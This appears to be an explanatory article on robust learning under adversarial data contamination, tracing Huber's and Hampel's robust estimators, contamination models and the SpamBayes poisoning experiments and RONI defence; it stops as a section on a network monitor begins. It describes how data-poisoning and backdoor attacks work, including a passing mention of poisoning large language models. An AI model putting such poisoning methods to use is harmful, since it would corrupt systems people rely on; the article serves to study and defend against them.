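# Robust learning under bounded adversarial data contamination and its use in algorithm design

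## What it means to learn when part of the data is hostile

Robust learning under bounded adversarial contamination is the study of how to learn from data when an attacker controls a limited share of it. Statisticians took up a version of the problem in the 1960s, after Peter Huber modelled samples in which a small fraction of the observations comes from the wrong source. Leslie Valiant brought it into the theory of machine learning in 1985, a year after introducing the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. Security researchers came to it through practical work. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known attack on training data took place in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

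A company trains a spam filter on 10,000 messages, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate", and an attacker controls 100 of them. The attacker's share of the data is called the contamination rate, written η, so here η = 0.01. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make a real spam filter, SpamBayes, useless. As *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026) explains, an attacker with half the data can make two different truths produce the same sample. No algorithm can then tell which one holds. The interesting cases have η well below one half.

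### Learning from clean data, and what the attacker spoils

When the data is honest, each message is an independent draw from the company's ordinary mail, with the correct label. The learner wants a rule with low clean-data error, which is the probability of mislabelling a fresh, untampered message. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses from a class of candidate rules the one with the smallest average loss on the training data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ERM picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that data. This works because, with enough messages and a class of rules that is not too rich, a rule's error rate on the training set is a good estimate of its error rate on new mail.

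An attacker breaks that link. The best rule now disagrees with up to 100 hostile messages, so a worse rule that matches them can make fewer training errors. The goal is still to fit only the uncorrupted data, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) stress in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. ERM's error therefore depends on what it is scored against. For an attacker who changes only labels, Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that ERM is already optimal when scored against the corrupted labels, with an error of about η, but its error against the original rule can reach 2η.

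Some of the damage remains however much data the learner collects. Suppose newsletters from one shop make up just under 1% of the company's mail, and the attacker flips the label on every one of them. The result looks exactly like honest data from a company whose staff regard those newsletters as spam. Collecting a million messages does not help if the attacker still controls 1% of them. Diakonikolas and Kane state more generally that, at a fixed contamination rate, no estimator's error goes to zero as the sample grows. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. That criticism is fair when the errors are accidental, but a model of an adversary is meant to be pessimistic.

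Error therefore has an unavoidable part and a part that more clean data can shrink. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, shows both in the simplest problem, finding the centre of a bell curve with variance 1. The median of n observations misses the centre by at most about 1/√n + η, ignoring constants. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, each term is 0.01. With a million observations, the first term falls to 0.001 and the second stays at 0.01. The error beyond the unavoidable part is called excess error, written ε. A guarantee for a classifier usually bounds its error by some multiple of η, plus ε.

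### Four attackers, each with 1%

How much protection a 1% cap offers depends on what the attacker gets to see and touch.

| Model | What the attacker sees | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | None of the sample | Sets up one source of bad messages beforehand; each training message comes from it with probability 1% |
| Malicious noise | The messages so far, none of the later ones | Rewrites the text and label of each message on which a 1% coin toss comes up heads |
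| Nasty noise | The whole clean sample | Picks any 100 messages and replaces text and label |
| Label-only corruption | The whole clean sample | Picks any 100 messages and flips their labels; the texts stay |

In Huber's model, the attacker chooses a source of hostile mail, Q, without seeing the sample. Each message is then drawn from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηQ, where D is the distribution of clean mail. The number of hostile messages is therefore random, usually between 80 and 120, and the attacker cannot remove a particular honest message.

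In Valiant's malicious noise model, the attacker can react to the messages that have already arrived but cannot choose which messages to corrupt, because coin tosses decide that. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 messages are genuine pharmacy receipts, and they are the only evidence in the data that the word "prescription" can occur in legitimate mail. The company will lose about one of them to the coin tosses.

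Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker can replace all 100 receipts with 100 messages of their own. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines two versions. In one, the number of replacements follows the same distribution as the coin tosses, and in the other it is always ηn, rounded down.

An attacker who can corrupt only labels has roughly the power of users who misreport mail with the "not spam" button. If the attacker chooses a distorted way of labelling before seeing the sample, theorists call this agnostic noise. In some real settings, the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels. NIST describes "clean-label" attacks on malware detectors, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools assign the label.

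Terminology and notation vary between fields and papers. Statisticians call nasty noise "strong contamination". Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, call it "bounded contamination", a term that can also cover any setting where the attacker's share is at most η. The notes by Bahng and Zhang mistakenly give "Huber contamination" as another name for the strong model, but Huber's attacker never sees the sample. Many statisticians write ε for the contamination rate, while learning theorists use it for excess error.

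### Which attacker is stronger, and by how much

Huber contamination, malicious noise, and nasty noise are ordered from weakest to strongest. A malicious attacker can imitate Huber's by drawing from the source Q whenever the coin comes up heads, and a nasty attacker can imitate a malicious one by tossing the coins itself to choose which examples to corrupt. An algorithm that withstands nasty noise therefore withstands the other two at the same rate. Label-only corruption is also weaker than nasty noise, but it can't be ranked against the other two. Its attacker can choose which examples to corrupt, which a malicious attacker cannot, but it cannot write new inputs, which even Huber's attacker can.

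Whether the extra freedom does extra damage depends on what counts as an efficient algorithm. Blanc and colleagues use the standard definition, under which both the number of examples and the computing time grow at most polynomially with the number of features d (for a spam filter, perhaps the words in its vocabulary). Doubling the vocabulary then multiplies both by some fixed factor, whereas exponential growth would square them.

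Without a limit on computing time, most of the difference between malicious and nasty noise disappears. A brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most training labels reaches an error proportional to η against both. But Klivans and colleagues point out that this search, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is NP-hard in the worst case even for linear classifiers, which add up one weight per word. Nobody therefore expects a fast method that always works. Similarly, according to Kamath, every robust method for estimating a mean before 2016 either took time exponential in the dimension or lost accuracy as the dimension grew.

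In principle, an attacker gains surprisingly little from seeing the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm that withstands an attacker who commits in advance can be modified to withstand one who can make the same kinds of change after reading the sample. The modified algorithm collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it, which disrupts the attacker's coordination. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. But the larger sample in their proof grows as the fourth power of the original, which for 10,000 messages means 10^16, before constants. They also show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable, so the owner of a spam filter may still have good reason to keep the training mail private.

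Blanc and colleagues found that the effect of letting the adversary remove chosen messages depends on whether the algorithm must work for every distribution of mail. If it must, any efficient algorithm for malicious noise yields an efficient one for nasty noise at the same noise rate, with about η of added error. This is because deleting honest messages amounts to changing the distribution of mail, and the algorithm already works for every distribution.

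If the algorithm may instead rely on one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Assuming that one-way functions exist (a basic premise of cryptography), Blanc and colleagues construct a task that an efficient algorithm can learn well under malicious noise at rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth, or any other fraction, of that rate. A malicious attacker can cancel an honest message only by adding a copy with the opposite label, so an algorithm that finds the same message with both labels can infer tampering. A nasty attacker can replace the original, which leaves no such contradiction. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the rate, because a malicious attacker can then achieve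 the effect of one replacement by adding two hostile copies.

### What the attacker wants

All four models concern tampering before or during training, which security researchers call poisoning. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and targets the finished model, as when a spammer rewords a message until the spam filter lets it through. Evasion changes one input, while poisoning changes the rule applied to everyone's mail. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself. NIST finds this most common in federated learning, where many participants send a server updates to a shared model, and in supply chains for ready-made models.

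Attackers poison data for different reasons. Some want to raise the average error until people give up on the system, as in the attack on SpamBayes. Others want to change one chosen prediction. For example, Nelson and colleagues also showed that an attacker could stop victims from receiving specific emails. Others want to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the later input.

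Average clean-data error is a good measure for only the first of these goals. NIST notes that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in routine performance monitoring. But a spam filter that blocks one contract offer to one recipient has practically the same average error as before, and a backdoor can leave clean-data error unchanged because honest mail never contains the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists undisturbed performance on clean data among the measures of a successful attack. A proof that clean-data error stays below 2% therefore helps a lot against sabotage but very little against a targeted attack, since the attacker may get to choose which inputs make up the 2%.

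### Estimates, bounds and three ways to use them

An influence function measures how quickly a trained model changes as one data point gets slightly more weight. For the spam filter, it ranks the training messages by their estimated effect on the model. Because it describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, adding up the separate influences of 100 coordinated messages can miss their combined effect. An older measure, the breakdown point, is the smallest contamination rate at which an attacker can push an estimate arbitrarily far.

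A certificate is a proved upper bound on the harm that any permitted attack can do, for instance that no choice of 100 hostile messages can push the error above 5%. The bound may be loose, with the true worst case at 2%. It also holds only under its assumptions, so this certificate guarantees nothing against 150 hostile messages. Experiments with successful attacks give lower bounds on the worst-case harm. The SpamBayes result proves that 1% contamination can do at least as much harm as the experiment measured. When an attack fails, however, a stronger one may still exist. Much of the field has only this experimental evidence. According to NIST, the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and many defences are in use because they appear to work.

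The least ambitious use of either kind of measure is to check a finished algorithm. The company trains its spam filter as usual, then works out how much 100 hostile messages could have changed it. The result affects only how much anyone should trust the filter.

A measure can also help the company choose an algorithm's settings. If the training procedure limits how much any single message can count, the company can compute a certificate for several values of the limit and weigh each certificate against accuracy on honest mail.

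The more ambitious use puts the measure inside the algorithm, as a test that the data must pass or as the objective that training optimizes. Nelson and colleagues proposed a simple defence of this sort, which tests each message and excludes it from training if adding it lowers accuracy. Bahng and Zhang describe a more general template, in which the algorithm checks a condition that clean data would satisfy, such as limited variance in every direction. If the check fails, the algorithm uses the failure to identify the examples responsible, removes them, and checks again. Such an algorithm is called a filter, in a different sense from a spam filter.

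Klivans and colleagues build the measure into the objective. For each candidate rule, their algorithm estimates how much corruption it would have taken to produce the observed data if that rule were the true one. A rule that disagrees with 300 of the 10,000 messages would have required corrupting at least 3% of them. They call this figure a "corruption certificate", although it is evidence about the data and not itself a bound on harm. The algorithm then looks for a classifier whose error, measured against each candidate in turn, exceeds that candidate's figure by at most ε. The true rule does not have to be identified, because its figure is at most about η, so the classifier's error on clean mail is at most about η + ε. The method needs a separate supply of unlabelled messages that the attacker has not touched.

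## From Huber to Hampel: estimators designed from robustness measures, 1964 to the 1980s

The earliest algorithms derived from a measure of robustness estimated one number, the centre of a bell curve. Statisticians wanted them to handle accidental errors in data rather than deliberate attacks. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected error rates from real data, such as 8–12% in a spot check of medical data at a clinic and 5–7% in seismogram readings. He concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule rather than the exception.

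John Tukey had shown in 1960 how poorly standard methods perform on contaminated data. Suppose 90% of the observations come from a normal distribution and 10% from another with the same centre and three times the spread. The efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%, so it needs roughly 1.4 times as much data as the best estimator for the same precision. The standard deviation is even more sensitive. On clean data it measures spread more precisely than the average absolute deviation, but it becomes less precise when about two observations in a thousand come from the wider distribution. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with seeing that departures from normality too small to notice cause the problem.

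### Huber's minimax estimator

In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber (1964) looked for the estimator that performs best under the worst-case contamination. He assumed Huber contamination at rate η, where the clean observations are normal with variance 1 around an unknown centre and the contaminating distribution, H, can be any distribution symmetric around the same centre. The estimate T minimizes the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over the data, for some function ρ. The function ρ(t) = t² gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median.

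The derivative of ρ, written ψ and called the score, measures how hard an observation at distance t pulls on the estimate. T is the point where the pulls cancel. In a large sample of n observations, its variance is about A/n, where

A = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

Huber measured robustness by the largest A that any permitted H can cause, and searched for the ψ that minimizes this maximum.

For the mean, ψ(t) = t, and A grows with the variance of H, so the worst case is infinite. The obvious repair is to clip the score: let ψ(t) = t for distances up to k, and hold it at k or −k beyond. Against a clipped score, the most harmful contamination lies entirely beyond k. Each hostile observation then adds the maximum, k², to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, the worst case is

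A(k) = [(1 − η)E(ψ²) + ηk²] / [(1 − η)(2Φ(k) − 1)]²,

where the expectation is over clean data. A small k wastes information from honest observations, while a large k gives hostile ones more pull. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best compromise:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = η/(1 − η).

At η = 0.1, the solution is k ≈ 1.14 and the worst-case A is 1.49. At η = 0.01, k rises to about 1.95, so the estimator leaves most of the data unchanged.

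That makes k = 1.14 the best clipping point, and Huber showed that no other ψ gives a better guarantee. He did this by finding the hardest distribution in the contaminated family. Its density is (1 − η)φ(x) up to distance k from the centre, and (1 − η)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) beyond it. The contamination adds probability only beyond k, and the total added is exactly η when k satisfies the equation above. If the data were known to come from this distribution, the best method in large samples would be maximum likelihood, which picks the centre that makes the data most probable. Its score is exactly the clipped ψ, and its A is again 1.49. So no estimator can guarantee an A below 1.49, and the clipped estimator never exceeds that value anywhere in the family.

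The tails of this distribution fall off exponentially, which surprised Huber, who had expected much heavier ones. The lighter tails make sense in hindsight, because moderately distant observations look like uncontaminated data and are harder to discount than very distant ones.

The algorithm starts from the median, clips each observation's deviation from the current estimate to the range −k to k, shifts the estimate by the average clipped deviation, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Hampel compared such methods on a data set of ten differences in extra sleep, in hours, between two drugs. Nine of the values lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median is 1.30, and a variant of Huber's estimator gives 1.38. Changing the 4.6 to 46 would raise the mean to 5.72 and leave the median at 1.30.

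Here the robustness measure was the objective in designing the algorithm, and it also determines the setting k, which one can look up given a value for η. The algorithm does not compute the measure when it runs. The method does require a value for η and a sound estimate of the spread of the clean data, because k is in units of that spread.

The symmetry assumption does not hold against an attacker, who will put all the hostile observations on one side. This shifts the estimate, and more data does not reduce the shift. With 10,000 observations and η = 0.1, random error in Huber's estimator is about 0.012, while a one-sided attack can move the estimate by 0.17. The variance that Huber minimized then accounts for only a small part of the error.

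If the aim is instead to minimize the worst shift, the best estimator is the median. Nagy (2025) gives the argument in *Robust Statistical Methods*. An attacker can turn a bell curve centred at 0 into a distribution symmetric around some point b, or into its mirror image around −b. These have the same shape and lie 2b apart, so any estimator that moves with the data must give estimates 2b apart and be wrong by at least b in one of the two cases. The median is never wrong by more than b. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) drops the symmetry assumption and minimizes combinations of shift and variance, which is closer to what a defender with a finite sample needs.

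### Hampel's influence function and design problem

Huber's method requires finding the hardest distribution in a neighbourhood of the model, and Nagy notes that explicit solutions exist only for relatively simple models. In a 1968 doctoral thesis, Frank Hampel took an easier route and studied the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination. Write T(F) for the value an estimator settles on when the data follow the distribution F, and δₓ for a distribution with all its weight at the point x. The influence function is

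IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Hampel's standard account, treats the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. For the mean, the curve is x minus the true mean, which is unbounded. For the median m, it is +1/(2f(m)) to the right of m and −1/(2f(m)) to the left, where f is the density of the data. For any estimator with a score ψ, it is ψ(x − T) divided by E[ψ′], so a bounded score gives a bounded influence. Around 1970, Tukey proposed a version for finite samples, which adds one observation at x, recomputes the estimate, and multiplies the change by the sample size. Decades later, work on how single training examples influence trained models used much the same idea.

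Hampel used this approach to define two summary numbers. The gross-error sensitivity γ* is the largest absolute value of IF(x) over all x. The breakdown point covers larger changes to the data. For a sample X of size n, it is the smallest fraction m/n for which changing m observations can make |T(X′) − T(X)| arbitrarily large, where X′ is the altered sample. It is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median. Huber compared these ideas to bridge engineering, where one wants to know both how far a bridge bends under a tiny load and what load makes it collapse.

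The influence function also determines an estimator's variance, because in large samples the quantity A is the average of IF(x)² over clean data. Hampel could therefore pose a design problem entirely in terms of influence: among estimators that are correct on clean data, minimize the average of IF² subject to γ* ≤ c. The solution again uses clipping, applied here to the score s(x) of the clean model, which for a normal distribution is the distance from the centre. The optimal ψ is s(x) − a, clipped at −b and b, where the constant a keeps the estimator correct on clean data.

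The proof takes a few lines. Multiplying ψ by a constant does not change the estimator, so one may fix E[ψs] at some value d. Because E[ψ] = 0,

E[(s − a − ψ)²] = E[(s − a)²] + E[ψ²] − 2d.

Only the middle term on the right depends on ψ, so the variance is smallest when ψ is as close as possible to s − a while staying between −b and b. That function is s − a with values above b replaced by b and values below −b replaced by −b.

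For normal data, a is zero and this is Huber's estimator again. Clipping at b corresponds to a cap of c = b/(2Φ(b) − 1), so the cap for k = 1.14 is 1.53. As b shrinks to zero, the estimator becomes the median and the cap falls to √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, the lowest possible sensitivity for an estimator of this kind.

| Estimator, normal data | A, clean data | Worst A, 10% symmetric contamination | γ* | Worst shift, 10% one-sided contamination | Breakdown point (large samples) |
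|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | 0 |
| Clipped at 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 0.17 | 1/2 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1/2 |

When the data is uncontaminated, clipping raises the variance by 8% relative to the mean, compared with 57% for the median. This small increase, in exchange for protection against contamination, explains why Huber's estimator became so popular.

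Hampel's recipe carries over to other models. For the spread of a normal distribution, it clips x² − 1 − a, and the limiting case is the median distance from the centre. Statisticians also designed influence functions by hand. In a Princeton study of 1970–71, a group including Tukey, Huber and Hampel simulated about 70 estimators under some 20 distributions, mostly with samples of 20. Hampel's designs, in which an observation's influence declines smoothly to zero with distance from the centre, did better than plain clipping when there were distant outliers. A follow-up tested the common practice of deleting outliers and averaging the rest. Deletion worked well when the bad values stood clearly apart and considerably worse when they sat in the flanks of the distribution, where an attacker could choose to put them.

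### The median under growing contamination

Influence functions give a quick estimate of the worst shift, which is approximately ηγ* at a small contamination rate η (Loh, 2023, lecture slides *Robust statistics*). For the median of a standard normal distribution, this is 1.253η.

The exact answer comes from the case where the attacker puts all the hostile observations far to the right. Only clean observations then lie below the median b of the mixture, so (1 − η)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))).

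| η | First-order estimate, 1.253η | Exact worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.0127 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | unbounded |

At 5% contamination, the approximation is good enough for most purposes. At 40% it gives about half the true figure, and at 50% it gives 0.63, even though the attacker can then move the median anywhere. A textbook by Hampel and colleagues, which Loh quotes, offers the rule of thumb that the extrapolation tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median those limits are 12.5% and 25%, where the approximation is 13% and 27% too low. It is always too low in this example, so anyone relying on it as a safety margin would underestimate how far an attacker can move the median.

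Both columns also assume Huber contamination. Under nasty noise, an attacker can replace observations in the left half with ones on the right, which moves the median to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + η). At η = 0.05 that is 0.126, almost twice as far as under Huber contamination.

The influence function is a local measure and the breakdown point a global one, so an estimator can have bounded influence and still have a breakdown point of zero. Nagy describes an example, a weighted average of the sorted observations in which the observation a fraction s of the way up the list gets weight proportional to s(1 − s). It is the most efficient estimator of this type for data from a logistic distribution. The extreme observations get very little weight, but it is not zero. If an attacker places 1% of the data at a huge value x, those points carry a total weight of about 0.0003, so setting x to a million moves the estimate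 by about 300. The influence function doesn't capture this because it is defined by holding x fixed while the contaminated share shrinks to zero, whereas a real attacker has a fixed share and can then choose x.

Nagy's opposite case is a rank-based estimator that has unbounded influence but still tolerates up to about 24% contamination. The influence of a single observation with infinitesimal weight grows without limit as the observation becomes more extreme, but the average influence of any fixed share of the data is finite.

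A high breakdown point is also not enough by itself. The median has the highest possible breakdown point, but 40% contamination can still move it by nearly one standard deviation. Huber (2002) said that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

### Why the approach stalled in many dimensions

A spam filter works with thousands of features. Suppose each of n observations is a list of d numbers, independent and standard normal around an unknown centre, and a statistician takes the median of each coordinate separately. An attacker who controls a fraction η = 5% of the data can choose points that are far out in every coordinate. Each median then shifts by 0.066, so the estimate moves a total distance of 0.066√d, which is 0.66 for 100 coordinates and 6.6 for 10,000. Loh gives the general rate as η√d,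 whereas the best possible error is of order η + √(d/n), where the attacker's contribution, η, does not grow with the dimension.

The data contain evidence of the mistake, but the coordinate-wise method misses it because it never examines the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase together. The hostile points are still only 5% of the sample when the data are projected onto that direction, and the median of the projected data is off by just 0.066.

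The same factor appears in Hampel's design problem. In linear regression with p inputs, clipping limits the effect of an extreme output, but an example with extreme inputs can still have unlimited influence. Statisticians therefore also reduced the weight of such examples. For this family of estimators and normal errors, Loh gives p√(π/2)/E‖x‖ as a lower bound on the sensitivity, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. With standard normal inputs, the bound is about 1.25√p, or 12.5 for 100 inputs. So even the least sensitive estimator in the family has a sensitivity that grows with the square root of the dimension. Huber's variance calculation also needs rethinking when there are many unknowns. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) revisits it for regressions in which the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample size.

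Tukey had a definition of the median that examines every direction. Take a candidate centre μ and any flat cut through it, and count the share of the data on one side. The smallest share over all possible cuts is the depth of μ:

D(μ) = min over unit vectors u of the share of points with u·(xᵢ − μ) ≥ 0.

The Tukey median is the point of greatest depth, which in one dimension is the ordinary median. For normal data with η below 1/8 and a large enough sample, Loh bounds its error by Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2η + 2C√((d + log(1/δ))/n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. For η = 0.05, this bound approaches 0.25 as the sample grows, in any number of dimensions, and it holds even if the attacker has seen the sample.

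Nobody knows how to compute it quickly in high dimensions. *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) cites a method for two dimensions that runs in about n log³ n time, but Loh says exact computation in d dimensions takes about n^(d − 1) steps. For 10,000 observations, that means 10^8 steps in three dimensions and 10^36 in ten.

Even computing the depth of one candidate point is hard. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2007) equates this task with the older problem of finding the hemisphere that contains the most points from a given set. That problem is NP-complete when both the number of points and the dimension can grow.

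A natural shortcut for approximating Tukey's depth is to try random directions and keep the worst one. Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira (2023) analysed this method in *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* for a broad class of well-behaved distributions that includes the normal. Random directions give good approximations in polynomial time for the deepest points and for points of depth near zero, but they take exponentially many steps for points in between.

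The earlier example with 100 coordinates shows why. A point displaced by 0.66 along the diagonal has a depth of about 0.25 in clean data. A typical random direction is almost perpendicular to the diagonal, so the displacement measured along it is only about 0.07 and the depth appears to be about 0.47. A badly shifted estimate therefore appears nearly central.

Other methods of the period estimated the shape of the data cloud along with its centre. In Nagy's example of 47 stars from a cluster in Cygnus, plotted by temperature and brightness, four giant stars are enough to pull the mean away from the other 43 and tilt the fitted ellipse. The minimum-volume ellipsoid, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, is the smallest ellipsoid that covers at least half of the points. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) uses the half of the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant,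 roughly the most compact half. Outliers then have no effect unless they fit into a compact half. Checking every half is impractical even for a sample of 100 points, which has about 10^29 of them.

Complexity theorists later confirmed that clever searching would not remove the difficulty in general:

- *The complexity of computing the MCD estimator* (2004) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed dimension and proves the problem NP-hard when the dimension can vary.
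- Bernholt, in *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute*, extended the hardness results to a long list of robust estimators, including the minimum-volume ellipsoid and least trimmed squares, which fits a regression to the subset of the data that it can fit best.
- According to Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, even a rough approximation of the smallest ellipsoid's volume is NP-hard in high dimensions if the ellipsoid may be arbitrarily elongated.

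Practitioners use fast approximations instead. The review *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) describes a fast deterministic version of the MCD and another version for data with more dimensions than observations. Such programs are useful against accidental errors but harder to trust against an attacker, because a guarantee for the true optimum may not apply to the subset the program returns. Bernholt constructed a data set on which the standard least-trimmed-squares routine in the statistics package R has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the correct answer.

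These hardness results concern particular estimators. They don't rule out others that are both fast and accurate in many dimensions, and computer scientists found some in 2016.

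## Spam filters, network monitors and malware detectors: security takes up the problem, from 2006

Ten years before those faster estimators appeared, security researchers encountered the problem in systems already in use. Spam and network traffic keep changing, so the owner of a detector retrains it regularly, often every week, on the data that has arrived since the last retraining. Much of that data comes from strangers, including the people the detector is meant to stop.

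Practitioners were not sure that poisoning mattered. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed the published evidence on spam filters that learn from word counts. In one trial, only 0.04% of spam messages with added random words got through the filter. A second attack, which relied on feedback to the spammer, worked but was impractical.

Both attacks aimed to get spam delivered, but an attacker can also try to make a detector block legitimate items. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2006 attack on Autograph, a worm-signature generator, in which a hostile machine induced the program to block legitimate traffic. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published the same year by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems that separates those that let harmful items through from those that block legitimate ones. The Berkeley group's best-known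 experiment was an attack of the second kind.

### SpamBayes and the 101 messages

Nelson and colleagues chose SpamBayes because it was popular, with over 700,000 downloads, and relied entirely on learning. They imagined an organization that periodically retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker can put any text in the body of a message but has little control over the headers. Every attack message enters the training set correctly labeled as spam. This attacker is weaker than even Huber's, who also sets the labels.

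SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If p is the share of spam messages that contain the word and q is the share of legitimate ones, the score is

p / (p + q),

before a correction that pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value. The filter then combines the scores of a message's most telling words and sorts the message into "legitimate", "unsure" or "spam".

Suppose a word occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, giving it a score of 0.2. If 101 hostile messages all contain the word, its score rises to 0.84. The same attack on a common word that occurs in 2,000 messages of each kind raises its score only from 0.50 to 0.51. The scores of rare words are therefore very sensitive to contamination. Although any particular rare word seldom turns up, most legitimate messages contain several rare words.

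The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, largely from the energy company Enron. Adding 101 hostile messages to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker needed to know nothing about the victim's mail except its language. In a separate test, the attacker wanted to block one particular message and could guess half of its words. Adding 100 hostile messages to a mailbox of 5,000 blocked the target message 32% of the time.

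Nelson and colleagues qualify the 1% figure by noting that the hostile messages were very long. When these made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. SpamBayes learns from words, and a contamination rate of 2% by message was about 86% by word. A cap on η protects a learner only if the algorithm also limits how much one example can contribute.

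### Reject On Negative Impact

The defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message in five steps:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail as a small training set, and another 50 with known labels as a quiz.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the quiz and compare how many messages each gets right.
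4. Repeat with five random draws and average the difference.
5. Leave the candidate out of the real training set if it makes the results much worse.

This is Tukey's finite-sample influence measure, computed by brute force, using accuracy on the quiz instead of the value of an estimate. Because the training set is small, the effect of a single message is large enough to see. One message among 21 carries about 5% of the weight, compared with 0.01% in a training set of 10,000. In the first test, every hostile message from the broad attack reduced the number of legitimate messages correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between the two numbers separated the hostile messages from ordinary spam perfectly.

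That test involved only 120 ordinary spam messages. The group later ran a larger one, with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages and 100 messages in each small training set and quiz. They also calculated the threshold instead of picking it by eye. RONI measured the effects of 50 ordinary messages and rejected any candidate whose effect fell more than three standard deviations below their median. It again caught every message from the broad attack.

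RONI's drawbacks were easier to see at this scale. With no attack under way, it rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam. The filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97% to 95%, although the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. Training took about 100 times as long. The group also worried that RONI would reject the first examples of a new type of spam, because these can look harmful when the filter has not been trained on anything similar.

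RONI did much worse against attacks on a single future message:

| Share of the target's words the attacker knew | Targets classified as legitimate, no defence | Targets classified as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. RONI measures harm on a set of past mail, and a message designed to block next week's contract offer may not measurably worsen the filter's performance on that set. A larger set would not help much unless it happened to include a message similar to the target. RONI also tests candidates one at a time, so it can miss messages that do harm only in combination.

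RONI uses the measure more ambitiously, as a test inside the training procedure, but it has no proven guarantees. Upper bounds on the damage that remains after outlier removal did not appear until 2017. The 2018 paper on Sever, a filter with guarantees in high dimensions, included a spam experiment.

SpamBayes users discussed the paper on the project's mailing list. One contributor suggested implementing RONI, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that they already did something like it by intuition when training the filter manually. Securelist, the antivirus company Kaspersky's research site, gives similar advice for the company's own spam model, which is to keep a benchmark set with known answers and validate the model against it. In its example of an attack, a company employee wants a rival's mail to be quarantined. A benchmark would catch this only if it contained mail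 from that rival.

### ANTIDOTE: robust statistics inside a network monitor

The Berkeley group next targeted a network monitor that learned from unlabeled data. It monitored Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes across the United States, and recorded the traffic on 54 links every five minutes. A week gave 2,016 measurements of 54 numbers each. The monitor learned what normal weeks looked like and raised an alarm when a measurement didn't fit that pattern.

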